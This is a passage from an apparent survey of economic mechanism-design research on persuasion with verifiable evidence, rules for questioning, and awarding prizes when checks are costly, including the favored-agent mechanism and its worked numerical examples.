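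Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, worked out what kind of evidence leads to the nested range condition. They call evidence *normal* if each type has one showing that is as good as all his others together, because anyone else who can produce it can also produce the rest. Evidence is normal if people can show all their documents at once. A person can then pass for anybody whose documents are among his own, so the condition holds.

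Normal evidence doesn't prevent all errors. In Bull and Watson's example, an archaeologist who has found a rare coin can show it or hide it. A judge who wants to reward archaeologists who found the coin can do so without error, but a judge who wants to reward those who found nothing can't tell them from those who hid the coin.

Researchers disagree about how often evidence is normal. Bull and Watson argue that it commonly is, while Wittman (2001) and a co-author suggest that Green and Laffont's condition may be too restrictive. The answer depends largely on whether time is short. A worker who has two good references but can show only one cannot prove that he has both, because people who have only the reference he shows can copy him. This limit makes Glazer and Rubinstein's problems difficult for the judge.

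### Finding the best rule

A speaker with five reports and time to show two can make ten statements, one for each pair, so a computer can try all 1,024 ways to accept some and reject the others. With 40 possible statements, there are about a trillion ways. The judge can't consider each statement separately, because the harm from accepting one depends on which others he accepts. If an undeserving speaker can already win with one statement, accepting another that he could make does no further harm in his case.

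Sher's result that finding the best rule is NP-hard leaves open whether a judge could quickly find a rule that is nearly as good. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas showed that in general he can't, unless P = NP. They measured a rule by how often it is right. The judge can always be right at least half the time by accepting everybody or rejecting everybody, whichever is better, so this method is within a factor of two of the best rule. They proved that, under the same condition, no fast method can guarantee a factor smaller than two by any fixed amount. So in some problems a rule exists that is almost always right, but no fast method can be relied on to find one that is right much more than half the time.

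These are worst cases, and limits on what speakers can show make the problem easier. If no type has more than two statements to choose from, Hoefer and his co-authors have a fast method whose accuracy is within a factor of 1.1 of the best rule's. Even so, if the best rule is right 99 percent of the time, the method is guaranteed to be right only 90 percent of the time, so it could make ten times as many errors. If types have up to three statements, the guaranteed factor is about 1.89, and the method may be right only 53 percent of the time even when a perfect rule exists.

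Sher found that a computer can solve the problem exactly and quickly when it meets a condition he calls *foresight*. Every deserving type must have one statement that is hardest to fake, meaning that any undeserving type who can make it can also make all the deserving type's other statements. For example, if every undeserving applicant who can show a doctorate can also show a bachelor's degree, a deserving applicant with both should show the doctorate. Foresight is weaker than normality because it doesn't require undeserving types to have a best statement.

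Under foresight, each L needs only one impostor, and the problem becomes finding the largest flow through a network. The producer's problem is a small example. Flow runs from deserving types to the undeserving types who can imitate them, and each type's share of candidates limits how much it can send or receive. Hawks and doves can send 20 percent each, but pretenders can receive only 30 percent. The largest flow is therefore 30 percent, which is also the lowest possible error probability. Sher showed that under foresight the judge gains nothing from asking questions or tossing coins.

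Foresight is sufficient but not necessary for the employer to do without randomizing. A worker with scores of 0.7 and 0.5 has no statement that is hardest to fake, because some undeserving workers share only his first score and others only his second. An employer who wants a good average still doesn't need to randomize in this case.

### Letting the speaker pick the card

In theory, it makes no difference who chooses the evidence in that employer's problem. Burdea and colleagues tested this in their Nottingham card experiment, which involved 540 students in all. In some sessions the judge chose which of the two cards to look at, and in others the speaker chose, after describing both. The researchers dealt the same cards in both versions, so neither version had luckier cards.

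The best rule requires the same high card either way, a 7 or more if a good hand has to total at least 11, but without commitment other outcomes are also possible. When the speaker chooses, in one equilibrium the judge gains nothing from the evidence. Speakers with good hands show their lower card, those with bad hands show their higher one, and the judge rejects everybody. A judge who picks the card can always do better than that by looking at one at random, so there was some reason to expect that giving up the choice would hurt him.

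Judges were right 77 percent of the time when the speaker chose the card and 78 percent when they chose it themselves. In sessions where a total of 9 was enough, the figures were 83 and 87 percent, compared with 64 percent when nobody showed a card and a theoretical maximum of 89 percent. Neither difference between the two ways of choosing was statistically significant, but each version had only eight independent groups of students, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage. Judges fell significantly short of the theoretical maximum at both thresholds when the speaker chose, but not when they chose for themselves.

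The similar averages conceal different behavior. Speakers with two different cards who claimed a good hand showed the higher card 96 percent of the time, and the judges then went mainly by its value. Judges who chose for themselves went mainly by whether the claim they checked was true. They caught a false claim in 30 percent of cases, compared with less than 4 percent when speakers chose what to reveal. As a result, the judges made different mistakes, as these acceptance rates for the sessions with a threshold of 11 show:

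| Hand | Number of hands in each version | Accepted when the speaker chose | Accepted when the judge chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, no card of 7 or higher | 591 | 14% | 23% |
| Bad, with a card of 7 or higher | 218 | 68% | 44% |
| Good, no card of 7 or higher | 51 | 43% | 69% |
| Good, with a card of 7 or higher | 580 | 87% | 88% |

Judges who chose the card accepted about 50 more of the bad hands without a high card, because they were lenient once a claim proved true. They accepted about 50 fewer of the bad hands with a high card, because they sometimes looked at the other card and found the lie, so the total number of bad hands accepted was about the same.

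That balance may be specific to this game. Burdea and colleagues caution that judges may do worse without control over what is checked when claims and evidence are more complex. They also tested only a problem in which the best rule needs no randomness. In the two-witness case, where theory does predict a loss when the lawyer picks the testimony, the judges' habit of checking at random would have been close to the best rule.

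## Longer exchanges, rebuttals and questioning, from 2006

The exchanges so far have consisted of a claim and a check, a single showing, or an argument and a reply. Interviews and hearings usually go on longer. With a single speaker, though, a judge who can take in only a fixed amount of evidence does no better with many rounds of questions than with one, even if he asks for one piece at a time and chooses each question in light of the last answer.

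### One round of questions is enough

In the procedure Sher studied, the speaker first claims to be a certain type. The judge then either rejects him or asks for some of the evidence that a speaker of that type would have, and accepts him if he produces it. For example, a job candidate who stresses her leadership may have to describe a project she led, while one who stresses her analytical ability may have to solve a puzzle.

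A longer conversation does not reduce errors if the amount of evidence stays the same. Suppose an employer has designed a long interview in which a candidate may show up to three documents. He could instead ask the candidate for her type and privately simulate the interview with a candidate of that type, making any random choices himself. If the simulation ends in rejection, he rejects her. Otherwise he asks for all the documents shown in the simulation. An honest candidate does as well as before. A liar now loses if she lacks any of those documents, whereas in the original interview she might have recovered by showing something else.

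Questions help only if the speaker can't predict them. In Sher's example, three facts each have the value 0 or 1, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The request is justified if the number of 1s is even. The speaker can show one fact.

If the judge asks nothing, his best rule is to accept anyone who shows a 0. This wrongly accepts the three types with a single 1, so he errs 3/8 of the time. If he asks for all three values and picks one at random for the speaker to prove, deserving speakers always win by telling the truth. Every undeserving speaker can claim to be a deserving type by misstating one value, and the lie goes undetected two times out of three. The four undeserving types therefore contribute a total of 8/3 expected errors across the eight types, so the error probability falls to 1/3.

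No rule does better. The types 100, 010 and 001 each differ from the deserving type 000 in one fact. Whichever fact the judge asks about, two of these three can give the same proof as 000. If 000 always wins, their chances of winning therefore add up to at least 2. The same holds for the other three deserving types, so the four sums total at least 8. Each undeserving type appears in three of the four groups, so the errors add up to at least 8/3. Rejecting a deserving type some of the time would add more error than it removes.

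The L-principle alone gives a lower minimum. It requires only that the errors on 000 and any two of its three neighbors add up to at least 1, which would allow an error probability of 1/2 for each undeserving type and 1/4 overall. Sher proved that when speakers can show any *k* of *n* aspects, the principle always gives the right minimum only if they can show all but one. The 2004 model, with one check and two aspects, meets this condition. For other cases he gave a different linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The best rule with random questions is therefore easy to compute, even though the best rule for a single showing is hard to compute in general.

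Questions also help in the problem of the five reports when only Anna speaks and can show two. Without them, the friend put the reports into two arbitrary groups and made four errors in 32 states. He could instead ask Anna to name three reports in her favor, then pick two of them at random for her to show. If only two reports favor her, she wrongly wins a third of the time. There are ten such states, so he makes 10/3 errors on average, which is the minimum for one speaker. Sher suggests that arbitrary groups can be an imperfect substitute for random questions.

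### When order matters

If each piece of evidence costs something, asking for everything at once may waste money, because a few pieces may settle the matter. Honryo (2018), in *Dynamic persuasion*, studies a speaker who pays to reveal verifiable arguments one after another until the speaker gives up or the judge reaches a verdict. Honryo found that the judge gains by committing to a partly random decision rule. In an earlier version of the model, in Honryo (2012), *Essays on Communication in Game Theory*, the speaker has a fixed number of pieces of evidence, some favorable and some not.

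Order also matters when a rival can reply, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's debate between Anna and Ben. *Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) models several speakers who try to persuade a judge in turn, and examines how the structure of consultations matters. The speakers choose what information to produce, rather than which known facts to show, so the results do not carry over directly to a judge who can hear only two arguments.

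### Why arguments against count for more

Some rebuttals bring up an option that nobody has proposed. For example, a politician wants to tax both capital income and inheritances to make the tax system more efficient. Her opponent wants neither tax, but answers that an inheritance tax alone would do the same. Many listeners would still take his remark as a point for the current system. Spiegler asked why in *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias in Multi-Issue Decision Problems* (2000), and published later work on the subject as *Argumentation in Multi-issue Debates* (2006).

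In the 2000 model, an argument is an example. There is an efficiency argument for taxing inheritances if at least one efficient tax system includes that tax, and a second such system adds nothing. An argument against a proposal is an argument for its negation. The full reform has both taxes, so any efficient system that lacks at least one of them provides an argument against it. The current system has neither, so any efficient system with at least one of them provides an argument against it. An efficient system with only the inheritance tax therefore provides an argument against both the full reform and the current system.

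Spiegler assumes that the ruling depends only on which kinds of argument exist for and against each side. He adds three conditions:

- A side that would win on each tax separately also wins when the debate covers both.
- If the arguments against the two sides are the same except that one side has the advantage of being the status quo, that side wins.
- More arguments against a side, or fewer against its rival, never turn that side from a loser into a winner.

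The table shows what follows if efficiency is the only other consideration and normally outweighs the advantage of the status quo. The current system is inefficient in all three cases.

| Efficient systems | Winner on capital income | Winner on inheritance | Winner of the whole debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both taxes | Reform | Reform | Reform |
| Both taxes, or inheritance alone | Status quo | Reform | Status quo |
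| Both taxes, or either one alone | Status quo | Status quo | Status quo |

In the last row, a tax system can be efficient with or without a capital income tax. The tie goes to the status quo, as it does for the inheritance tax, so the status quo wins the whole debate. The middle row is less obvious because each side wins on one tax. But the arguments for and against the two full proposals are the same in both rows, so if the ruling depends only on those arguments, the status quo must win in the middle row too.

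Spiegler used the same kind of comparison to show that only the arguments against each side matter in the combined debate. Any such debate has a counterpart in which the two partial reforms have the same merits and the arguments for and against both full proposals are unchanged. In the counterpart, the arguments for either tax on its own are exactly the arguments against the status quo, and the arguments against either tax are those against the reform. These two sets of arguments therefore determine the outcome on each single issue, which in turn determines the outcome of the whole debate.

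With more considerations, either the status quo always wins or there is one smallest set of merits on which the reform must be beyond challenge to win. If that set consists of efficiency and sound public finances, a partial reform that achieves only efficiency is enough to defeat the full one. The same partial reform might lose to the status quo in a separate debate.

The bias depends on letting debaters contradict themselves. In the last row of the table, the defender of the status quo argues against both the inheritance tax and the capital tax by citing each to show that the other is unnecessary. Spiegler showed that if debaters may not both use an example on one issue and attack it on the other, a ruling can depend only on the arguments in favor. Under some further assumptions, the side whose best merit is more important wins.

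These results do not show that the judge is making a mistake, because Spiegler's model has no correct ruling. It also has no probabilities and no debaters who choose what to reveal, so there is no error probability to minimize. The bias follows from conditions on how people settle arguments, so anyone who finds it unreasonable has to reject one of those conditions. The first condition is the easiest to doubt, because a listener may care whether a partial reform is efficient even if it doesn't change the list of arguments for either side.

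### A circle of lies

A judge who can check nothing may still benefit if liars find it hard to invent a good answer. The earlier models rule this out because their speakers always find the best lie. Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, assumed instead that people start from the truth and change it only as much as the rules suggest.

The judge announces a *codex*, a list of rules of the form "if you answer this, you must also answer that". No two rules may make opposite demands on the same person. A speaker whose true answers satisfy the codex gives them. Otherwise he finds a rule that his true answers break, changes the answer as that rule requires, and checks whether the new set of answers satisfies the codex. If it doesn't, he starts again from his true answers with another rule. If no rule leads him to answers that satisfy the codex,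 he tells the truth and fails to persuade the judge.

In one example, the judge asks whether a person's attitude to each of three scenarios is positive (Y) or negative (N), and wants to accept only people whose three true answers agree. If he announces that the second and third answers must equal the first, anyone can pass by repeating his first answer. If he instead announces that the second must equal the first and the third must equal the second, some people fail. A person whose true answers are YNN changes the second and gets YYN, which still fails. But a person who starts with YYN only has to change the third to pass.

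The codex that works puts the scenarios in a circle, with the first following the third. If the answers to two successive scenarios differ, the answer to the remaining one must equal the later of the two. A person with YNN has different answers to the third and first scenarios, so the second must equal the first, which leads him to YYN. That fails as well. The six undeserving types lead to one another in a loop:

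YNN → YYN → NYN → NYY → NNY → YNY → YNN.

All three codexes accept exactly YYY and NNN, but the last is the only one under which every undeserving speaker fails. Going from one lie to the next doesn't help him either, because he only moves around the circle.

Glazer and Rubinstein proved when such a trap is possible. Suppose two undeserving types are linked whenever they differ in one answer. The judge can reject every undeserving type and accept every deserving speaker who tells the truth if and only if each connected group of undeserving types contains a loop. This condition is easy to meet when few types are deserving. It fails if the judge asks which of three solutions to a problem are suitable and wants to accept people who find exactly one suitable. A person who finds none suitable is one answer away from three deserving types and from nobody else, so a rule that rejects his true answers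 leads him to a lie that the judge accepts.

Sometimes the judge can succeed only if deserving people lie, as with the applicants who had to exaggerate their experience by a year. Similarly, a judge who wants people who agree with him on at least two of three issues can demand agreement on all three, with a codex that leads people to overstate their agreement by one issue. People who agree on two issues then pass, while those who agree on only one still fail.

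The researchers tested the idea online with people who had taken a course in game theory. Participants said whether they went to bed before midnight, which of two cakes they preferred, and whether they were born on an odd or even day. They then saw six rules and had to imagine that they badly wanted to enter a lottery open only to people whose answers obeyed them. Two of the eight possible combinations of answers obeyed all six. Among participants whose original answers passed, 80 percent gave a passing answer, compared with 54 percent of those whom the rules led to a passing answer and 36 percent of those whom the rules did not. Successful participants in the last group took a median of 317 seconds, compared with 125 in the first.

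The order of the three groups fits the model, but the model predicts that nobody in the last group passes. In a version meant to trap every undeserving participant, 34 percent of them passed, compared with 81 percent of the deserving ones. At those rates, the codex leads to fewer errors than accepting everyone or rejecting everyone only if between about 30 and 78 percent of speakers are deserving. Participants had little at stake, and people with more to gain might search longer.

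### Questions that hide their purpose

A published codex helps liars as well as honest people. In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) let the judge keep his criteria hidden. Honest people answer truthfully. A manipulator ignores the truth and chooses at random among the answer sheets that fit the patterns he has noticed in accepted ones. A manipulator of skill *d* notices every pattern in which the answers to up to *d* questions determine the answer to another.

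Suppose a judge wants scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If he asks about each field directly, a manipulator with *d* = 1 notices that anyone who says no to one field must say yes to the other two to pass, so the manipulator always passes. The judge could instead ask whether the scholar knows each of three books, one on law and economics, one on law and history, and one on economic history. If people know a book exactly when they are interested in both its fields, deserving scholars know either one book or all three. No single answer now determines another, so the manipulator guesses among eight answer sheets, four of which pass. With seven well-chosen questions, the judge can reduce the manipulator's chance of passing from 1/2 to 1/3.

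For any fixed *d*, this chance falls toward zero very quickly as the number of acceptable types grows. With *n* acceptable types, the judge can find a set of questions in which no *d* answers determine another. If the set has *N* questions, the manipulator chooses among 2<sup>*N*</sup> answer sheets and at most *n* of them pass, so his chance is at most *n*/2<sup>*N*</sup>. The set can grow exponentially with *n*. A codex, by contrast, works most easily when few types are acceptable.

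A badly chosen extra question can help the manipulator by revealing a new pattern. In one example with four acceptable types, adding a fourth question raises his chance of passing from 3/4 to 4/5. A manipulator with *d* of at least *n* − 1 always passes, whatever the judge asks. Glazer and Rubinstein also assume that he cannot copy an accepted answer sheet. That may be reasonable for a new questionnaire, but an employer who uses the same one for years has to expect successful applicants to share their answers.

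## Awarding a prize when every check costs money, from 2014

An employer who can hire only one of several applicants needs to know who is best, but every applicant has a reason to exaggerate. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) worked out how to award such a prize when the judge can check anyone but must pay for each check. Under the best rule, the judge names a default winner in advance and checks nobody unless someone else makes a strong enough claim.

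### The model

A judge has one prize to award. Each claimant knows how much value *t* the judge would get from awarding it to him, but the judge knows only how likely each value is. The values are independent, so one claimant's value reveals nothing about another's. The judge can pay *c* to check a claimant, which reveals his value exactly and costs him nothing.

Every claimant wants the prize, even one who would make little use of it. For example, each town wants the new hospital, and each university department wants the new post. Unlike in the models of loans and taxes, claimants neither pay nor receive money, so a claimant caught lying can only lose the prize. Ben-Porath and colleagues argue that the absence of payments is often realistic, since a funding agency would hardly ask researchers to pay for their grants.

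The judge wants the highest average value after paying for his checks, rather than the fewest errors.

### Naming a default winner

Ben-Porath and colleagues call the best rule a *favored-agent mechanism*. It works as follows:

1. Before anyone speaks, the judge names a favored claimant and announces a threshold.
2. Each claimant states his value, and the judge subtracts the cost of checking him. The result is the net claim.
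3. If no rival's net claim exceeds the threshold, the favored claimant wins without a check.
4. If a rival's net claim does exceed it, the judge compares all the net claims, including the favored claimant's, and checks the highest. That claimant wins if he told the truth. Otherwise the prize goes to somebody else.

Suppose Clara and David are competing for a grant. Each has a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.08. The judge favors Clara and sets the threshold at 0.32, so David's claim counts only if it is above 0.4. If he claims 0.3, Clara wins even if her own value is 0.1. If he claims 0.7 and she claims 0.5, the judge checks David. If she claims 0.9 instead, the judge checks her.

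Neither David nor Clara can gain by lying. When David claims less than 0.4, Clara wins whatever she says. When he claims more, she can win only by claiming more than he does, and the judge will then check her claim. David can never win without a check. This would be true even if they had overheard each other's claims, so the rule does not depend on what they expect from each other.

### Where the threshold comes from

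Suppose David's net claim is *v*. The judge can give Clara the grant without a check, which is worth her average value *E*[*t*]. Or he can ask for her claim too and check the better of the two, which is worth *E*[max(*t* − *c*, *v*)] on average. He is indifferent between these options when *v* = *t\** − *c*, where *t\** solves

*E*[*t*] = *E*[max(*t*, *t\**)] − *c*.

Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that *t\** − *c* is the best threshold once the judge has chosen whom to favor. The equation sets Clara's average shortfall from *t\** equal to the cost of a check, counting any value above *t\** as no shortfall. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is *t\**²/2. If a check costs 0.08, *t\** is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.32.

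The judge listens to David, whose value is only 0.4 while Clara's average is 0.5, because David is useful as a fallback. If the judge asks Clara for her claim, there is a 40 percent chance that her value is below 0.4, and he then chooses David for a net value of 0.32. Otherwise he chooses Clara, whose value then averages 0.7, or 0.62 after the cost of the check. The average is 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.5, the same as the judge gets by giving Clara the grant unchecked.

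Let *x* be the lowest claim by David that counts. The judge's average payoff is then

1/2 + (1 − *x*³)/6 − *c*(1 − *x*).

The first term is what he gets by always choosing Clara. The second is what he gains by switching to David when David is better and his claim counts. The third is the cost of the checks, which take place whenever David's value is above *x*. With *c* = 0.08, the results are:

| Lowest claim by David that counts | Chance of a check | Judge's average payoff |
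|---|---|---|
| 0 (the judge always checks the higher claim) | 100% | 0.587 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.601 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.608 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.599 |
| 1 (the judge never checks) | 0% | 0.500 |

A judge who could see both values for free would get 0.667 on average. The best rule gets 0.059 less: 0.048 goes on checks, and 0.011 is lost because the wrong person sometimes wins. In 8 percent of all cases, Clara wins even though David's value is higher. This happens only when both values are below 0.4, so the judge never loses much.

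The rule is still useful when checks are expensive. If a check costs 0.3, always checking the higher claim yields only 0.367, which is worse than choosing at random. But a judge who favors Clara and considers David only if he claims more than about 0.77 gets 0.522.

### Whom to favor

The judge should favor the claimant with the highest *t\** − *c*. If two claimants tie, as Clara and David do, he can choose either one or toss a coin before they speak.

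Claimants who are expensive to check have an advantage. Suppose checking David costs 0.18 instead of 0.08. His *t\** is then 0.6 and his *t\** − *c* is 0.42, compared with 0.32 for Clara, so the judge should favor David. The judge then gets 0.596 on average, compared with 0.571 if he favors Clara. It makes sense to favor the claimant who costs more to check because the judge checks the favored claimant least often.

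The judge should also favor a claimant whose value is less uncertain, because there is less to learn from checking him. If David's value is always between 0.4 and 0.6, his average is the same as Clara's, but his *t\** − *c* is about 0.50 when a check costs 0.08. The judge should therefore favor him and consider Clara only if she claims more than about 0.58. A claimant whose values are generally higher is also a better choice, but the chance of outstanding values doesn't matter. If Clara is outstanding, she wins whether or not the judge asks for her claim, and changing the likelihood of values above *t\** doesn't change *t\**.

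The favored claimant may still win only rarely. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a claimant who has an average value of 1 and is very expensive to check. His rival's value lies between 0.99 and 1.99, and checking the rival costs almost nothing. The judge favors the first claimant, but he wins only slightly more than 1 percent of the time because the rival's net claim is nearly always above the threshold of 1. Still, being the favorite never makes a claimant worse off.

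This gives claimants a reason to keep poor records or otherwise make themselves hard to check, which hurts the judge. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that a judge may have to change the rule if claimants can influence the cost of checks. A government that names a favored town may also look biased, even if it chose the town for good reasons, so it may prefer to treat all towns alike and accept a lower payoff.

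If the judge can keep the prize, he can treat himself as another claimant, whose value is known and who costs nothing to check. Suppose the grant money would be worth 0.4 to him elsewhere. Clara's average value is higher, at 0.5, but her *t\** − *c* is only 0.32, so keeping the money should be the default. It is the better default because the judge knows exactly what the money is worth. He then awards the grant only if somebody's net claim exceeds 0.4, which raises his average payoff from 0.608 to 0.624.

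### Why no cleverer rule does better

A judge could design a more complicated procedure, with several rounds of claims and checks. To show that this wouldn't help, Ben-Porath and colleagues started from the fact that a liar wins only if the judge doesn't check him. His chance of success therefore depends on his claim, not his true value, so a rule keeps everyone honest if it keeps honest the claimants who are least likely to win by telling the truth.

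Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that a claimant with value *t* wins, and *q*(*t*) the chance that he wins after a check. Let *φ* be his lowest chance of winning, whatever his value. In the example, *φ* is 0.4 for Clara, because she always wins when David's value is below 0.4, and zero for David. Somebody who falsely claims the value *t* wins with probability *p*(*t*) − *q*(*t*), so nobody gains by lying if this is never more than *φ*. Because checks cost money, the judge makes only as many as he needs, which means *q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) − *φ*. His payoff is then the sum over all claimants of

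*E*[*p*(*t*)(*t* − *c*)] + *φc*.

The judge therefore subtracts the cost of a check from the winner's value, but saves some of that cost by guaranteeing a claimant some chance of winning. A larger guarantee means fewer checks, but the judge must give the prize to weak claimants more often.

The original proof that the favored-agent mechanism strikes this balance best is long. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) give a shorter one in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*. They hold the guarantees fixed and work out how good the winner can be. The chance that the winner's value is above a level *α* cannot exceed the chance that anybody's value is, which is 1 − *α*² in the example. It also cannot exceed 1 − 0.4*α*, because Clara's value is below *α* with probability *α*, and she must then win at least 40 percent of the time.

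The second limit is tighter when *α* is below 0.4, and the first when it is above. The average value of the winner equals the sum of these chances over all levels of *α*, so it can be at most

∫₀^0.4 (1 − 0.4*α*) d*α* + ∫_0.4^1 (1 − *α*²) d*α* = 0.368 + 0.288 = 0.656.

The favored-agent mechanism reaches the limit at every level, so no rule with the same guarantees can select a better winner. The judge pays for a check 60 percent of the time, which costs 0.048 on average and leaves 0.656 − 0.048 = 0.608.

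The same reasoning works for any guarantees. The judge gives the highest net values as large a chance of winning as he can, then the next highest, and so on until he needs all the remaining chance to meet the guarantees. This always produces a threshold. For a given threshold, his payoff rises linearly with each guarantee, so he loses nothing by giving the whole guarantee to one claimant.

### Honesty whatever the others say

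Erlanson and Kleiner also explained why the best rule keeps people honest even if they know what the others have claimed. Many rules don't have this property. In a simple example, a claimant's value is low or high and a rival makes claim A or claim B, with all four combinations equally likely. The table shows how often the claimant wins under two rules.

| Rule | Claimant's value | If the rival claims A | If the rival claims B | Average |
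|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| First | High | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | Low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | High | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the claimant doesn't know what his rival said, his lowest chance of winning is 0.2 under both rules. The judge therefore has to check and confirm high claims with probability 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and never has to check low ones. If the claimant does know, his lowest chance under the first rule is 0.2 after claim A and zero after claim B, an average of 0.1. To keep him honest, the judge has to raise the chance of a check by 0.1 for both low and high claims. Under the second rule, his lowest chance is 0.2 after either claim, so the judge needs no extra checks.

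The second rule gives the claimant the same average chance for each value. It doesn't reduce the rival's chances, because the claimant still wins 30 percent of the time against claim A and 50 percent against claim B. Erlanson and Kleiner proved that the judge can rearrange the chances in this way for any rule under which people are honest when they don't know the others' claims. The new rule keeps people honest whatever the others say, with the same chances of winning for every value and the same average cost of checks. The result can fail if checks are imperfect, if what one claimant knows affects what another wants, or if the judge faces a more general decision than awarding one prize.

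### Votes and specific claims

Sometimes the judge must decide on a proposal that affects everybody. A chief executive may be considering an investment that some division heads want and others oppose. Each head knows how much it would help or hurt the company through his own division, and the chief executive wants to invest if the total effect is positive. She can pay consultants to check what any of them says. Erlanson and Kleiner (2020), in *Costly verification in collective decisions*, found that the best rule lets each person choose between a simple vote and a specific claim.

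A vote for the proposal counts as a fixed positive number and a vote against it as a fixed negative number, both of which the judge sets in advance. A specific claim counts at its stated value, moved toward zero by the cost of checking it. The judge adopts the proposal if the total is positive. She checks a claim only if it is decisive, meaning that the ruling would be different if its author had voted instead of making it.

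Suppose a vote counts as 3 or −3 and a check costs 1. The head of sales claims that the investment would bring in 8, which counts as 7 after subtracting the cost of a check, and two others vote against it. The total is 1, so the company will invest if the claim is true. If the head of sales had simply voted in favor, the total would have been −3. His claim therefore changes the decision, so the consultants check it. If one of the other two had voted in favor, the total would have been 7 with the claim and 3 with a simple vote. The company would have invested either way, so the chief executive would not have paid for a check.

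A false claim can't help the person who makes it, because the consultants expose it if it is decisive and it makes no difference otherwise. People who support the proposal only mildly therefore just vote. In the example, a supporter gains from making a specific claim only if his true value is above 4, because a claim of 4 or less counts for no more than a vote.

This protection works against a single liar, but two people can get around it by lying together. Suppose the head of production truthfully says that the investment would cost 9, which counts as −8, and two supporters each falsely claim 8. The total is 6. If either supporter had simply voted, the total would still have been 2, so neither claim is decisive and nobody checks them. If both had voted honestly, the total would have been −2 and the company would not have invested.

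Giving all mild supporters the same weight leads to some wrong decisions, but it saves money. The weakest supporters are the least likely to get their way, so they have the most to gain from exaggerating. If the judge gives their votes more weight, they have less reason to lie, and she can check everybody else's claims less often. Erlanson and Kleiner show that she should always do this to some extent, because a small change affects few decisions but reduces checking on nearly all claims.

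Erlanson and Kleiner apply the result to the European Commission, which approves a large merger if its benefits to consumers outweigh the harm. The Commission requires companies to document any efficiency gains they claim. Erlanson and Kleiner suggest it might do better to credit every merger with a standard gain, even without documents, and to discount claims that are expensive to verify. It should also work out which claims would change its decision before investigating any of them.

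### Several prizes and too few checks

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman showed in 2019 that a judge who has several identical prizes and pays for each check should name several favored claimants instead of one. The rule is different when the number of checks is fixed. In 2024, Erlanson and Kleiner considered a judge who has more prizes than checks, such as an immigration office that can't examine as many applications as it has work permits to give out. He can't just give the prizes to those who claim the highest values, because some winners would go unchecked and people with low values would lie.

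The best rule awards some prizes on merit and the rest by lottery. In one example, three claimants compete for two prizes, the judge can check one person, and each claimant's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Solving the equations in the paper gives two cutoffs, at about 0.35 and 0.45. A claimant wins on merit if his value is above 0.45 and among the two highest, or if it is the highest of the three and lies between the cutoffs. The judge checks one of the merit winners and awards any remaining prizes by lottery.

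Because of the lottery, even the weakest claimant wins about 35 percent of the time, which is as often as he would win by falsely claiming a very high value. With a single check, the judge in this example gets 1.223 on average, which is close to the 1.25 he would get if he could see all three values. He would get 1 if he awarded both prizes at random.

But people are honest under this rule only if they don't know what the others have claimed. Somebody with a value of 0.2 who knew that both his rivals were above 0.45 would lose if he told the truth. If he claimed a high value, he would win whenever the judge happened to check the other winner.

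### When the judge does not know the odds

To compute *t\**, the judge has to know how likely each value is, but such prizes are often rare, so he may have little experience to go on. Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, looked for the rule with the highest average payoff under the worst possible odds. Many rules tie by this standard, so they also required that no other rule do at least as well under all possible odds and better under some. In each case they studied, a favored-agent mechanism meets both requirements, and the choice of favorite and threshold doesn't depend on the cost of checks.

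The thresholds for Clara and David depend on what the judge knows. The last column shows what he would get if their values were in fact spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each check cost 0.08.

| What the judge knows | Threshold for a net claim | Payoff he can guarantee | Payoff if values are evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value is between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.593 |
| Each value also averages 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
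| The values also are independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.601 |
| The exact odds | 0.32 | 0.608 | 0.608 |

In the second row, the judge never checks anyone, because no net claim can exceed 1. If the values may be related, a strong claim by David could be a sign that Clara is even better, and checking David would then be a waste. The judge should therefore consider David only if David's net claim is higher than Clara's highest possible value. If the values are independent, David's claim gives no information about Clara's value, so the judge can consider any net claim above her average.

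Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, reached a similar conclusion for a judge who knows only each claimant's average value. He can guarantee himself the most by giving the prize to the claimant with the highest average, without asking anyone anything. In the worst case, the claimants know no more about their values than he does, so checking what they know is pointless. This standard is very cautious, because grant applicants usually know something about their own projects, and a judge who assumes they don't will miss the chance to learn it.

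### Claimants who arrive one at a time

The favored-agent mechanism assumes that all the claims arrive before the judge decides. When options arrive or come up for inspection one by one, economists have mostly studied searches in which nobody lies. In a classic 1979 model by Martin Weitzman, a searcher pays to inspect options one at a time and stops when the best so far reaches a cutoff *t\**, which solves *t\** = *E*[max(*t*, *t\**)] − *c*. The equation for the favored claimant's threshold is the same, except that it has *E*[*t*] on the left instead of *t\**.

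Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that their equation appears in a later model by Laura Doval, in which the searcher may also take an option without inspecting it. Suppose one option is left, its value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and an inspection costs 0.08. If the best option so far is worth less than 0.4, the searcher should take the last one without inspecting it. If it is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, he should inspect the last one before choosing. If it is worth more than 0.6, he should stop.

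These models leave out the need to keep claimants honest. Erlanson and Kleiner raise the open question of what a judge should do if claimants arrive over time and he has a fixed number of prizes and checks for the whole period. He would have to rule on each claimant without knowing who will come later, and each check he used would leave fewer to deter later liars.

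## Checks after the award, limited penalties and imperfect checks, from 2017

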